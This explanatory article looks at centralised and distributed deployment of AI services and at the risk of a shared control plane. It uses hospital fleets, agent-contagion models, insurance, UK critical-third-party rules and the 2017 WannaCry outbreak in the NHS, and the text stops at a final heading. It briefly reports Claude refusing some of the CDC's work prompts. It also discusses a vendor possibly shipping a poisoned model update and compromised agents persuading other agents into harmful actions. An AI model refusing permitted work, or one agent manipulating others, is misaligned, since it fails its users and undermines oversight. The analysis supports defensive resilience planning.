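# Centralised and distributed deployment of AI services, and the risk of a shared control plane

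## What a control plane is and how AI services are deployed

Organisations run AI services in two broad ways. In a centralised deployment, one team or company configures, updates and stops the whole system from one place. In a distributed deployment, each site installs and maintains its own copy. Organisations face the same choice for the laptops, phones and servers around an AI service, and most use a mixture. Central management is cheaper and a repair reaches everyone at once, but a mistake or an intruder can spread the same way. Hospitals show this trade-off, because their staff depend on shared computer systems at all hours and a failure can delay care.

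### A ward laptop and its administrators

A nurse on a hospital ward uses a Windows laptop to open patient records and to ask an AI model for a draft discharge letter. The IT department, perhaps in another city, has enrolled the laptop in Microsoft Intune, a cloud service for managing an organisation's computers and phones. This type of software is called endpoint management software, and an endpoint is any device a person works on.

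An administrator can manage this laptop from a web page. Microsoft lists restarting it, starting a virus scan, changing its local administrator password, making it fetch the latest policies, and wiping it, which restores the factory settings and removes all data. Microsoft also says a help desk can lock devices through Intune, but the list of actions for Windows machines has no lock, so the closest option for a stolen Windows laptop is to wipe it or remove the organisation's data. The administrator can work from anywhere, but the laptop must be online to receive a command. One command can go to up to 100 devices at once. If several commands are pending for the same device, a wipe takes precedence and the device ignores the others.

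A control plane is the part of a system that configures, updates, authorises or stops the other parts. The laptop's control plane consists of the Intune service, its web console and the accounts that can sign in to it. The data plane does the work users want, in this case showing the nurse a patient's chart. Both terms come from network routers. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains that a router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. The guide also argues that control planes fail more often because they have more parts that can fail. To launch one virtual server, AWS's control plane has to find a physical machine with room, attach a network connection and storage, issue credentials and apply security rules. Once the server is running, far less can go wrong. The guide bases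 this argument on complexity and gives no failure counts.

An AI model has the same two parts. Its data plane takes the nurse's request and returns a draft. Its control plane determines which version of the model answers, which accounts may use it and which safeguards apply.

A fleet is a group of devices, servers or software agents under common management. The hospital's laptops are one fleet. A set of AI agents (programs in which a model takes actions with software tools) can be another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a control plane for hundreds of agents. It has a register of their identities, a policy engine that checks their actions as they run, and a quarantine that can suspend one agent or a whole class.

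Blast radius is the share of a fleet or customer base that one fault or compromise can reach. A dead disk affects one laptop, while a bad policy sent to every laptop affects the whole fleet. Engineers limit the blast radius by dividing systems into modules that AWS's *Fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes as fault containers. Writers on AI agents sometimes use the term slightly differently. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) defines it as the most damage a single action can do, and recommends nested limits on the agent, starting with a sandbox and then restricting files, network access, request rates and spending. Both senses apply to a command from a control plane, which is a single action that can affect the whole fleet.

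### Four arrangements

The nurse's request for a discharge letter could go to a model under any of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can stop it | Who patches it | What still works when the link is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The provider; the customer can withdraw its own staff's access | The provider | Nothing that needs the model |
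| Vendor's software in the customer's own cloud | The customer, by accepting a new version from the vendor | The customer or its cloud company | The customer and its cloud company, using the vendor's releases | The model, if only the vendor's link fails; nothing on a ward that cannot reach the cloud |
| Devices on site under remote management | The vendor or head office | The vendor or head office; staff on site can pull the plug | The vendor or head office | Local work on the last settings received, until any time-limited permission expires |
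| Open-weight model that the site runs alone | The site | The site | The site | Everything on the site's own network |

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over a network. *DTScribe* (2026), an engineering study that ran models on a consumer graphics card, found that hosted services were faster and could offer larger models. However, their users depended on the network and the provider's reliability, and an update by the provider could make earlier results impossible to reproduce. Users of a hosted model are also subject to the provider's rules. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, the model made by the AI company Anthropic, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency could not change the model directly. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt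 the service to the agency's work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The customer's head office also has a control plane, which it can use to stop everyone in the organisation from using a model. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, although the products were still working and Anthropic had not withdrawn them. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its enterprise version of Claude, and on 3 March the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, suspended access for its staff.

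The lawsuit that followed produced an unusually detailed account of the second arrangement, in which a vendor's software runs in a cloud that the customer controls. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version of Claude this way for national security work. According to undisputed evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down the model after supplying it, and could not see the department's prompts. The model changed only when a new version replaced the old one entirely, and the department and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it.

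The remaining risk was the next delivery. The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation, then warned more narrowly that the company might supply a poisoned update. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, drew the same distinction in a parallel case and told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The California judge ruled for Anthropic in August, noting that the government's record gave no reason why testing before deployment would miss hidden biases. But in September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under another law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" the company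 might manipulate Claude's design. Whatever one makes of the law, it is fairly clear that removing a vendor's remote access stops it from interfering with a running model, but leaves the customer dependent on its own tests for whatever the vendor ships next.

The ward laptop itself belongs to the third arrangement, as does a server in the hospital basement that a vendor maintains from its own offices. The computing happens on site, so a cut network link does not stop it at once. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a draft architecture for systems of AI agents, describes this as an edge deployment, in which a central control plane distributes policies and models and the local equipment keeps running through interruptions. A lease, meaning a permission that lapses unless the centre renews it, would limit how long the equipment could run without the link. The local system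 would then be unharmed by an hour's interruption but might shut down after a week. While the link is down, the laptop receives no patches and nobody can wipe it remotely.

In the fourth arrangement, the site downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run, and operates it with no remote manager. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan does this with Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters, on a single machine with eight graphics processors inside the hospital's closed network. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents (2026)* reports that the hospital's system called the right components in all four trial runs for 12 of 13 work scenarios. The test shows that one hospital can run a very large model by itself, but it did not measure any benefit to patients.

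Running a model locally protects it from an outside provider's outages and price changes, but the site may still depend on others for the software and components underneath. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that local operation eliminates dependence on outside providers. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), which describes running such models inside a radiology department, warns that local hosting alone does not rule out leaks through software flaws, misconfiguration or tampered components. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for summarising health records, points out that the site must also package, monitor, upgrade and tune the model. A site with only one engineer may have to delay patches when that person is away.

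### Where the computing happens and who can change it

Where computers are located and who controls them are separate questions, so the four arrangements do not form a single scale from the provider's data centre to the hospital basement. The blast radius of a bad command depends mostly on control. If one Intune account can manage ten thousand laptops spread across a hundred hospitals, the laptops share one control plane, and an administrator could remotely wipe them all in a hundred batches of 100. Conversely, a hundred hospitals can rent servers in the same building while each holds the only keys to its own.

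Moving a system therefore does not have to change who controls it. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital AI platform that can run in a central cloud, a regional cloud or on the hospital's premises without changing its coordination logic. Sharma and Shah make it a principle of their architecture that where a system runs is independent of who controls it. They ask for a statement of where authority over policy lies in each deployment, because a diagram of the machines will not show this.

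AWS runs data centres around the world, but AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* lists several services whose control planes sit in a single American region. Creating or deleting a storage container anywhere depends on that region, because AWS checks there that the name is unique. If the region fails, a hospital that keeps its files in Frankfurt can still read them but cannot create a new container.

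Control also has to be assessed separately at each layer. A hospital may run an open-weight model with no remote manager on a server that head office patches through the same console as the ward laptops. The model then belongs to the fourth arrangement and the server to the third, and a wipe command from the console erases both.

Sites that share no control plane can still fail together, a possibility that Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh examine in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026). When many organisations use the same model, its errors appear in all of them at the same time, and different models trained on similar data can have the same effect. This is called common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they depend on the same thing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore proposes that an organisation's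 register of agents should list the model, prompts, tools and credentials that each agent shares with others.

If two services work with probabilities r₁ and r₂ and fail independently, at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Suppose a hospital has two AI services, each available 99% of the time. If they failed independently, it would have neither for about 53 minutes a year. If every failure came from a sign-in system that both used, it would have neither for more than three and a half days a year. A shared control plane is also a common cause of failure, and one that somebody can operate.

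### Three kinds of trouble

If Intune is unavailable for an afternoon, the ward laptop keeps working, but the hospital cannot make changes such as pushing out a patch or wiping a laptop stolen that afternoon. AWS's *Static stability* calls a system statically stable if it continues in its existing state when something it depends on fails. A virtual server already running on AWS, for example, does not need the control plane to stay up, or even to restart. Because the control plane may be unavailable in an emergency, AWS advises customers to keep spare capacity running in advance instead of requesting it then.

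If an AI agent needs fresh permission from the control plane for every action, an outage of the control plane stops the agent. Sharma and Shah want it to stop, or to fall back on safe behaviour stored in advance, because they do not think an outage should let it act unsupervised. This seems right for an agent that orders drugs but wrong for a screen that displays a patient's allergies, so a hospital probably needs different rules for the two. In a simulation of healthcare agents, *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) found that incident rates rose about 2.8 times during control-plane outages. The simulation assumed a single outage probability of 0.5% a month, so it is better evidence that the risk exists than of its size.

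A control plane that is working properly can still spread a faulty change. It delivers a broken driver or a badly chosen policy to every machine it manages, and the machines install it. Static stability does not protect against this. The usual defence is a staged rollout, in which the administrator sends a change to a small group of machines first and expands the rollout only if that group stays healthy. Administrators normally fix the problem by sending another change through the control plane, but if the first has left the laptop unable to start or reach the network, a technician has to go to the ward to repair it.

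An intruder can also take over the control plane. With an administrator's account, they need no malicious software, because the control plane already has a wipe command and laptops run it no matter who is using the account. After a March 2026 attack on the medical technology company Stryker, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned of attackers misusing legitimate endpoint management software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly calls the control plane of an agent fleet the system's highest-value target, because whoever controls it has the authority of every agent.

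CISA recommended phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and roles that limit what an administrator can do and which devices their commands can reach. It also recommended requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact commands such as a wipe. Limiting which devices an account can reach also helps against faulty changes, because an account confined to one hospital's laptops cannot break another's. Second-person approval helps less against faulty changes, because the reviewer usually has the same test results as the person who prepared the update and will approve it in good faith.

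## What central management saves and what a shared failure costs

A hospital group that manages all its computers from one console pays less for upkeep and fixes security holes sooner, but one bad command can reach every ward. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare the savings with the risk. The costs and probabilities in the examples below are invented, and real ones would vary widely.

### Upkeep and patching

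A central system costs a fixed amount F each year, however many sites it serves. This pays for the software, the engineers who test updates and somebody on call at night. Each site adds a smaller yearly cost v for enrolling its machines and answering its staff's questions. If the sites look after themselves, each spends m a year. For N sites, central upkeep costs F + vN a year and local upkeep costs mN. If m is larger than v, the two are equal when N = F/(m − v), and central upkeep is cheaper for any larger number of sites.

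If F is £2 million, v is £5,000 and m is £25,000, the break-even point is 100 sites. A group of 200 hospitals would pay £3 million centrally or £5 million locally. A group of 50 would pay £2.25 million centrally or £1.25 million locally, and should probably let each hospital manage its own deployment. The weak point in this calculation is m. A hospital with one overworked engineer may have low upkeep costs because the engineer skips updates, and the unpatched machines do not appear in its accounts.

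Central management also saves money by installing patches sooner. Let k be the number of serious flaws a year for which a patch exists, d the number of days sooner that a central team installs it than the sites would, h the daily chance that an intruder exploits the flaw at an unpatched site, and L the cost of an intrusion. Central management then saves each site roughly b = k × d × h × L a year, and the break-even point falls to F/(m + b − v). With ten flaws a year, a lead of 20 days, a daily chance of one in 10,000 and a cost of £500,000 per intrusion, b is £10,000, and central upkeep becomes cheaper above 67 sites instead of 100.

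AI is likely to increase the daily risk of running unpatched software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. Central management does not help with a flaw until the vendor has a fix. Once a fix exists, attackers with such tools need less time to build an attack, so sites that patch late face a greater risk each day. Central management can reduce that risk by installing fixes sooner, but testing an update before sending it to everyone takes up some of the time saved.

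### Two hundred hospitals

If 200 hospitals each run their own system, with an independent 5% chance of an outage in any year, an average of ten hospitals have an outage each year. If they all use one shared service that is better run and has only a 1% chance of failing, but fails for all 200 at once, the average falls to two. The shared service is therefore the better choice if only the average number of outages matters.

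Harm probably grows faster than the number of hospitals down at once, which would make the count a poor measure of it. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances take patients to its neighbours, another laboratory can run its urgent tests, and staff can come over to help. When the neighbours are down too, none of this works. If any hospital might rely on any other, X failed hospitals include X(X − 1)/2 pairs that can no longer help each other, a number that grows roughly with the square of X.

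Suppose harm equals the square of the number of hospitals down, so that one hospital down alone counts as one unit. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected harm is 10² + 9.5, or 109.5, for the separate systems. For the shared service it is 1% of 200², or 400, which is nearly four times as much even though the shared service has a fifth of the outages. To match the separate systems, the shared service would need a yearly chance of failure of about 0.27%.

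| Arrangement | Average number down in a year | Average number down in the worst 5% of years | Expected harm (number down, squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate systems, 5% chance each | 10 | 17 | 109.5 |
| One shared service, 1% chance | 2 | 40 | 400 |
| One shared service, 1% chance, plus a 2% chance of a local outage at each hospital | 6 | 47 | 420 |
| Two services for 100 hospitals each, 1% chance each | 2 | 40 | 202 |
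| Ten services for 20 hospitals each, 1% chance each | 2 | 22 | 44 |

The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals down is a guess. For a whole country the square is probably too steep, since a hospital in Cornwall does not take ambulances from Newcastle. Separate systems and a single shared service come out equal at an exponent of about 1.55, and the shared service is better below that. The choice therefore depends on how much hospitals rely on one another in an emergency, which a planner could at least try to measure.

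Two other simplifications bias the comparison in opposite directions. First, the calculation treats all the separate outages in a year as if they happened at the same time. Most would not overlap, and ten outages on ten different dates cause about ten units of harm, not 109.5. Correcting for this makes the shared service look much worse, lowering its break-even chance of failure to about 0.025%. Second, the calculation assumes that outages at the separate hospitals are independent, but hospitals that maintain their own systems can still fail from a common cause. If a tenth of each hospital's 5% risk came from a flaw in software they all use, the average would stay at about ten outages a year, but expected harm would rise from 109.5 to about 289.

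The third row of the table includes local failures that a shared service cannot fix, such as power cuts and severed cables. With a 2% chance of such a failure at each hospital, the average number of outages rises from two to six. Expected harm barely changes, because nearly all of it comes from the one year in a hundred when everything fails.

Splitting the hospitals into groups has a much larger effect. Ten services for 20 hospitals each would have the same average number of outages as one service and about a ninth of the harm. A small service may be less reliable than a large one, though, so the 1% in the last two rows is optimistic. Each new control plane also costs another F. With the costs above, running two control planes would use up the entire saving from central management for 200 hospitals, or three if the planner counts the value of faster patching. A cheaper method is to keep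 one console and give each administrator authority over a single region. That limits the reach of a mistaken or malicious command, but a failure of the console's service would still affect every region.

### Fleets of AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which proposes the register of agents mentioned in the previous section, formalises this reasoning. It examines how risk changes as the number of AI agents running on the same underlying model grows large. Nagaraj is at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee is at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and describe the paper as preliminary.

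In their model, each agent's harm has a separate part, which is random and independent across agents, and a shared part. The shared part is usually zero, but with probability p a common shock, such as a bad model update, adds an amount M to every agent's harm. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst cases, much like the worst-5% column in the table. As the number of agents grows, the separate parts average out to their mean μ, but the shared part does not average out. If the worst cases are a fraction w of all cases, and p is no larger than w, expected shortfall per agent approaches Mp/w + μ, compared with an ordinary average of Mp + μ.

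In the paper's example, M is 1, p is 3%, w is 5% and μ is 0.15, so the average harm is 0.18 and expected shortfall settles at 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the common shock, expected shortfall would have fallen towards 0.15. The hospital example follows the same pattern. With separate systems, about 8% of 200 hospitals are down in the worst 5% of years. With 2,000 hospitals the figure would be about 6%, closer to the 5% average. With one shared service, it is 20% for either number of hospitals.

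This result requires the separate parts to be truly independent and the shock to hit everyone at the same instant, but it does not require harm to grow quadratically. One of the paper's examples is a set of triage assistants that share a clinical model. An update that worsens the model's judgement harms the patients of all the assistants together, so adding assistants gives no protection. The decline may also go unnoticed. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a model whose answers get worse still replies on time and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is up will not detect the problem.

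A compromise can also spread from agent to agent, for example through shared passwords. Nagaraj and Lee model a fleet whose agents are linked at random, with an average of c links each, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. The branching ratio, cq, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent infects. If the ratio is below 1, outbreaks die out after reaching a few agents. If it is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fraction S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−cqS). At a branching ratio of 2, S is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into isolated blocks limits the damage from a single starting point to S divided by the number of blocks, so eight blocks reduce 80% to 10%. This limit does not hold if an attacker can start in several blocks at once, and the exact threshold assumes random links, which real networks do not have.

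Network blocks may not be enough to protect agents that read one another's messages, because a compromised agent can ask another to do something harmful and give a plausible reason. Suppose one compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average through technical links and persuades another 0.4. Each figure is below 1, so an outbreak spreading by either route alone would die out. But if a persuaded agent can go on to infect others by both routes, the figures add up to 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, a risk that an audit of the network alone would miss.

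Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents can make correlated mistakes even if they share no model. If each agent copies its peers to some degree, and copies them more when conditions are bad, their mistakes rise and fall together although nothing technical connects them, and part of the risk again does not average out. Splitting the fleet into m groups whose agents copy only members of their own group helps. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the excess risk never rises as m grows and tends to zero, but they do not prove how fast it falls. In their simulation it fell roughly as m^(−1/2), so halving it took four times as many groups. The excess was about 0.12 with a single group, 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64.

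This last result holds only if the groups face independent conditions, and a pandemic or a market panic reaches all of them. The whole effect also requires AI agents to copy each other more under stress, which nobody has yet tested. Nagaraj and Lee cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which unprompted language models copied others less than human finance professionals did. The numbers throughout are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee regard estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem, because a fleet may have had only one such event, or none.

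Another theorem in the paper applies to remote wipes. If a harm cannot be undone, checks that run after the action do not reduce the shared part of the risk. In the basic model, only taking the dangerous power away from the agents or exposing fewer of them to the same shock reduces it. In the paper's example, halving the exposed share of a fully exposed fleet lowers the risk from 0.304 to 0.157. Requiring a second administrator to approve a wipe is among the measures that work because, unlike an alarm that goes off afterwards, it acts before the data is gone.

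### The monoculture argument

Security specialists had this argument about ordinary software long before AI agents. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six colleagues compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop. Most ran Microsoft's operating system, so one flaw in it exposed nearly all of them to the same attack. The group also thought that Microsoft tied its products together tightly, partly to keep customers from leaving, and that the added complexity caused more flaws. They recommended that governments and critical industries avoid depending on a single system.

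Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, was less worried about uniform systems when he returned to the subject in 2010. He argued that machines with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, so even the worst outbreaks reach only a small share of the potentially vulnerable machines. Diversity is also expensive, because an organisation with two systems needs staff who understand both. Crops are protected by hundreds of varieties, but software buyers can choose from perhaps two or three. A mixed network may even be less secure than a uniform one if an intruder needs only one way in, because each extra system adds another.

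The table partly supports both positions. Moving from one shared service to two nearly doubles the chance that something fails, from 1% to 1.99%, and the average number of hospitals down in the worst 5% of years stays at 40. But expected harm falls by about half, from 400 to 202, because all 200 hospitals are then very unlikely to go down together. Whether two suppliers are worthwhile therefore depends on whether the purchaser wants to avoid any outage or mainly a national one. Using different suppliers helps an intruder who wants to steal one hospital's records, but makes it harder for an attacker to stop every hospital at once.

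A larger fleet is a better target, which the table does not account for. It assumes a 1% chance of failure whether the service has 20 customers or 200. That is reasonable for a cut cable, but Nagaraj and Lee show that if an attacker's reward grows with the size of the fleet while the cost of the attack does not, the shared risk per agent rises as the fleet grows. Using different models also protects AI services less than using different operating systems protected computers. A technical exploit often fails on a different product, but a persuasive false story is written for the task rather than for a particular product, and there is no strong reason to expect another model to reject it.

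### Why one buyer does not deal with it

Hospitals might all choose a shared service even though it can raise the total harm, because joining lowers each hospital's own chance of an outage. When 199 of the 200 hospitals have joined, the supplier can truthfully promise the last one that its chance of an outage will fall from 5% to 1%. Yet in the squared-harm calculation, its joining raises expected harm across all hospitals by about 3.7 units. If the hospitals that are down share the harm equally, about half of the increase falls on the new member, which will now lose its computers on the same day as all its neighbours. The other half falls on the other 199, which have one fewer place to send patients.

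The new member would care about its own half if it knew about it, but it probably does not. Shelby argues that firms which build on the same few models acquire a dependency that no single firm can see or remove on its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Queen Mary University of London study partly funded by Microsoft, finds the same problem along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the user knows its uses, but neither knows both. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared, and some risks appear only when parts from different companies are combined.

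Better information would not solve the other half of the problem, because the hospital does not bear the harm to its neighbours. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about connected firms under attack, which spend too little on prevention when left to themselves. The shortfall grows the further trouble at one firm can spread to the rest. A hospital can still take useful steps alone, such as keeping paper routines that work or a second supplier under contract, but it cannot decide how many other hospitals use the same supplier.

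### Insurers

An insurer that covers all 200 hospitals is exposed to the shared risk, because a single outage could make it pay every claim at once. Suppose an outage costs a hospital £1 million. With separate systems, the insurer pays out £10 million in an average year, and a fund of £20 million is enough in all but about one year in 860. With the shared service, it pays out £2 million on average, so it could charge each hospital a fifth as much. But one year in a hundred it owes £200 million. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it can make cover for a more reliable service harder to sell.

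Trout and colleagues, 37 people from insurers, universities and AI companies, think that AI already carries the risk of a shared failure. Three model providers supply over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one of them could lead to claims from many customers. Most of the cover for such claims is "silent", meaning that an ordinary cyber or liability policy written without AI in mind may turn out to include it. Insurers have neither priced this cover nor counted how much of it they have sold. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents, though the two surveys asked different people different questions.

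The report recommends that insurers offer explicit cover for AI agents, track how much AI exposure they hold, and share data on incidents. But it advises them to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. A hospital could then insure against its own AI agent sending a wrong letter, but not against a provider outage that affects every hospital. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it leaves the shared risk uninsured. For the largest disasters, the report suggests other arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, a mutual insurer for AI developers, and government guarantees. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial reason to want this market to grow. The advice to exclude provider failures is more believable because it runs against that interest.

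### UK financial regulators

Financial regulators in the UK have gone furthest in treating a shared supplier as a risk in its own right. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had monitored banks' reliance on a few suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). At the time, regulators could only press each bank to manage its own suppliers, which does little about the risk that arises when banks all choose the same one. A 2023 act of Parliament let the Treasury name a supplier as a critical third party, meaning one whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

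The Treasury first used its power to designate critical third parties in July 2026. It named the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and three regulators began to oversee them jointly on 13 July. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more followed on 17 November. The reason for acting had become more concrete in October 2025, when a cloud outage hit many financial firms (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

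According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), suppliers on the list must identify and manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. Tech Monitor reports that they must also run resilience tests and assess themselves regularly. The regulators can demand information from these suppliers and make and enforce rules for them. The regime does not require banks to spread their business among more suppliers, and it does not limit how many banks may use the same one. In the hospital example, this means trying to reduce the 1% and speed up recovery without changing the 200. That may be the practical choice, since firms forced to use separate systems would lose the savings described above. But the shared supplier would have to become several times more reliable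 to match separate systems.

The regime covers AI only in part. None of the nine companies is chiefly a developer of AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Banks do reach many models through the big cloud companies, so the new oversight covers some of their dependence on AI providers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that financial firms consider highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In the same month, the European Central Bank published research finding that a small group of AI providers could expose banks to shared risks even when each bank used the technology for a different task (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*).

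Each bank also remains responsible for its own suppliers. UK rules require it to decide how much disruption to each important service is tolerable and show that it can stay within that limit. Shelby would extend those limits to AI that is running but producing wrong results, and would have firms rehearse a fallback for each model they cannot easily replace. The regulators are asking until 19 January 2027 for views on how to recover the cost of their oversight (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). This regime covers only services to the financial sector. A hospital that rents servers from the same four cloud companies may benefit from any improvement they make, but under this regime no regulator examines what their failure would do to hospitals.

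## WannaCry in the NHS, 2017: fleets maintained site by site

In 2017 the National Health Service (NHS) in England had 236 trusts, the public bodies that run its hospitals and many other services, and each maintained its own computers. This arrangement resembled the separate systems in the example of 200 hospitals. On Friday 12 May a malicious program called WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts. It spread between trusts without needing a shared control plane, and a fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for about two months.

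### How the worm moved

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment for the key. It was also a worm that copied itself from machine to machine through a flaw in Windows network file sharing. An infected computer searched for others it could reach and sent them a malformed request. Any computer that lacked Microsoft's fix then ran a copy of the worm and began searching too. The worm could spread without anyone opening an attachment and without an administrator's password. NotPetya, a more destructive worm that appeared the following month, exploited the same flaw.

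The trusts had separate IT departments, but their networks were connected. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the worm spread over the internet and N3, the broadband network that linked every NHS site in England. Organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit, and 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust.

Patching a computer therefore protected its neighbours as well. Suppose each infected machine would infect four others if none were patched, a branching ratio of 4. Patching more than three-quarters of the machines, spread evenly, would bring the ratio below 1, and the outbreak would die out. A trust that skipped the patch saved its staff some work but exposed everyone else on the network to part of the risk.

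A security researcher stopped the worm that evening by registering a web address. Each copy tried to contact this address when it started, and went ahead only if it got no answer, so copies that could reach it stopped locking computers. The address was in effect a crude control plane, which anyone could have claimed because the worm's makers had not registered it.

Many trusts probably escaped infection because of timing. Of the 34 infected, 29 were in the NHS's North region or its Midlands and East region. NHS England, which ran the emergency response, believed this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day. So the trusts that escaped were not necessarily better protected.

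### Disruption and cost

The attack disrupted at least 80 trusts, about a third of the total. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them, and another 46 reported disruption but no infection. Some of these had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, because central advice had not reached them in time. Others could not get records or test results from an infected trust, or had cut their own connection to N3. The worm also infected 595 GP practices (family doctors' surgeries), about one in 13.

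Staff at infected trusts could not open patient records or send out test results. Five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals, and two more needed outside help to keep treating emergency patients. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of 19,494, using the normal ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but this is fairly weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because NHS England relied on trusts to report harm through the usual channels and did not count the diverted patients or the cancelled GP appointments.

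The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health did not know what the disruption had cost. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (Lung, 2026), an article for the staff who operate heart-lung machines, gives a figure of £92 million and describes it as revenue lost over four days. That description is hard to believe, because it would mean about £4,700 for every cancelled appointment, far more than a typical hospital visit costs. The National Audit Office lists overtime, IT consultants and data restoration among the costs, so repairs probably account for much of any total that large.

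### Warnings that nobody had to follow

Microsoft released the patch in March 2017. NHS Digital, then the health service's national IT body, emailed trusts on 17 March asking them to install it within eight weeks, and again on 28 April asking them to install it within two.

NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Lung blames Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but it ran on about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment. The unpatched Windows 7 devices weaken the case for local upkeep more than unsupported ones would, because installing a patch is much cheaper than replacing an old machine.

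NHS Digital could advise trusts but could not make them act. Its security inspections were voluntary. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out who had installed the patch, so on the day of the attack national officials had to ask every trust to confirm by midnight that it had done so. By Sunday evening, 44% of GP practices had the necessary patches.

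NHS Digital thought the trusts had misunderstood the risk, and did not accuse them of neglect. Trusts generally overestimated how ready they were for an attack, and the vulnerable ones were not acting on NHS Digital's advice. The National Audit Office found no clear link between infection and the health regulator's rating of a trust's leadership, although the regulator's inspections had not focused on computer security. If well-run trusts were also exposed, telling each trust to manage better would probably not have been enough.

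A central team with the power to install patches would probably have protected most of the Windows 7 machines within eight weeks. It could not have patched some scanners that ran Windows XP internally, because their manufacturers maintained them and the trusts could not update them. NHS Digital said that properly managed firewalls, which filter traffic between a trust and the internet, would have kept the worm out even where computers were unpatched. Each trust could have managed its own firewalls properly if somebody had checked.

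### Separate upkeep did not make failures independent

With the 5% yearly chance of an outage used in the earlier example, 236 independent trusts would have about 12 outages a year, or roughly one a month. WannaCry caused 34 in a day. The trusts were separately managed, but they had a common-cause failure because they used the same operating system on connected networks and many had put off the same patch.

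The attack gives some support to both sides of the monoculture argument. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries through one flaw in Windows, as Geer's group had feared. But it locked devices at only 14% of English trusts, which fits Schneier's view, though the researcher also helped limit the damage. Using different versions of Windows does not seem to have helped. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions, some unsupported, which made their systems harder to manage.

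WannaCry did not infect the Spine, which holds the NHS's central databases of patient information, or NHSmail, its national email service. This is modest evidence for central maintenance, since a few systems with a specialist team are easier to protect than thousands of ward computers. But trusts that had disconnected themselves from the network could not reach these systems.

### The move to central monitoring

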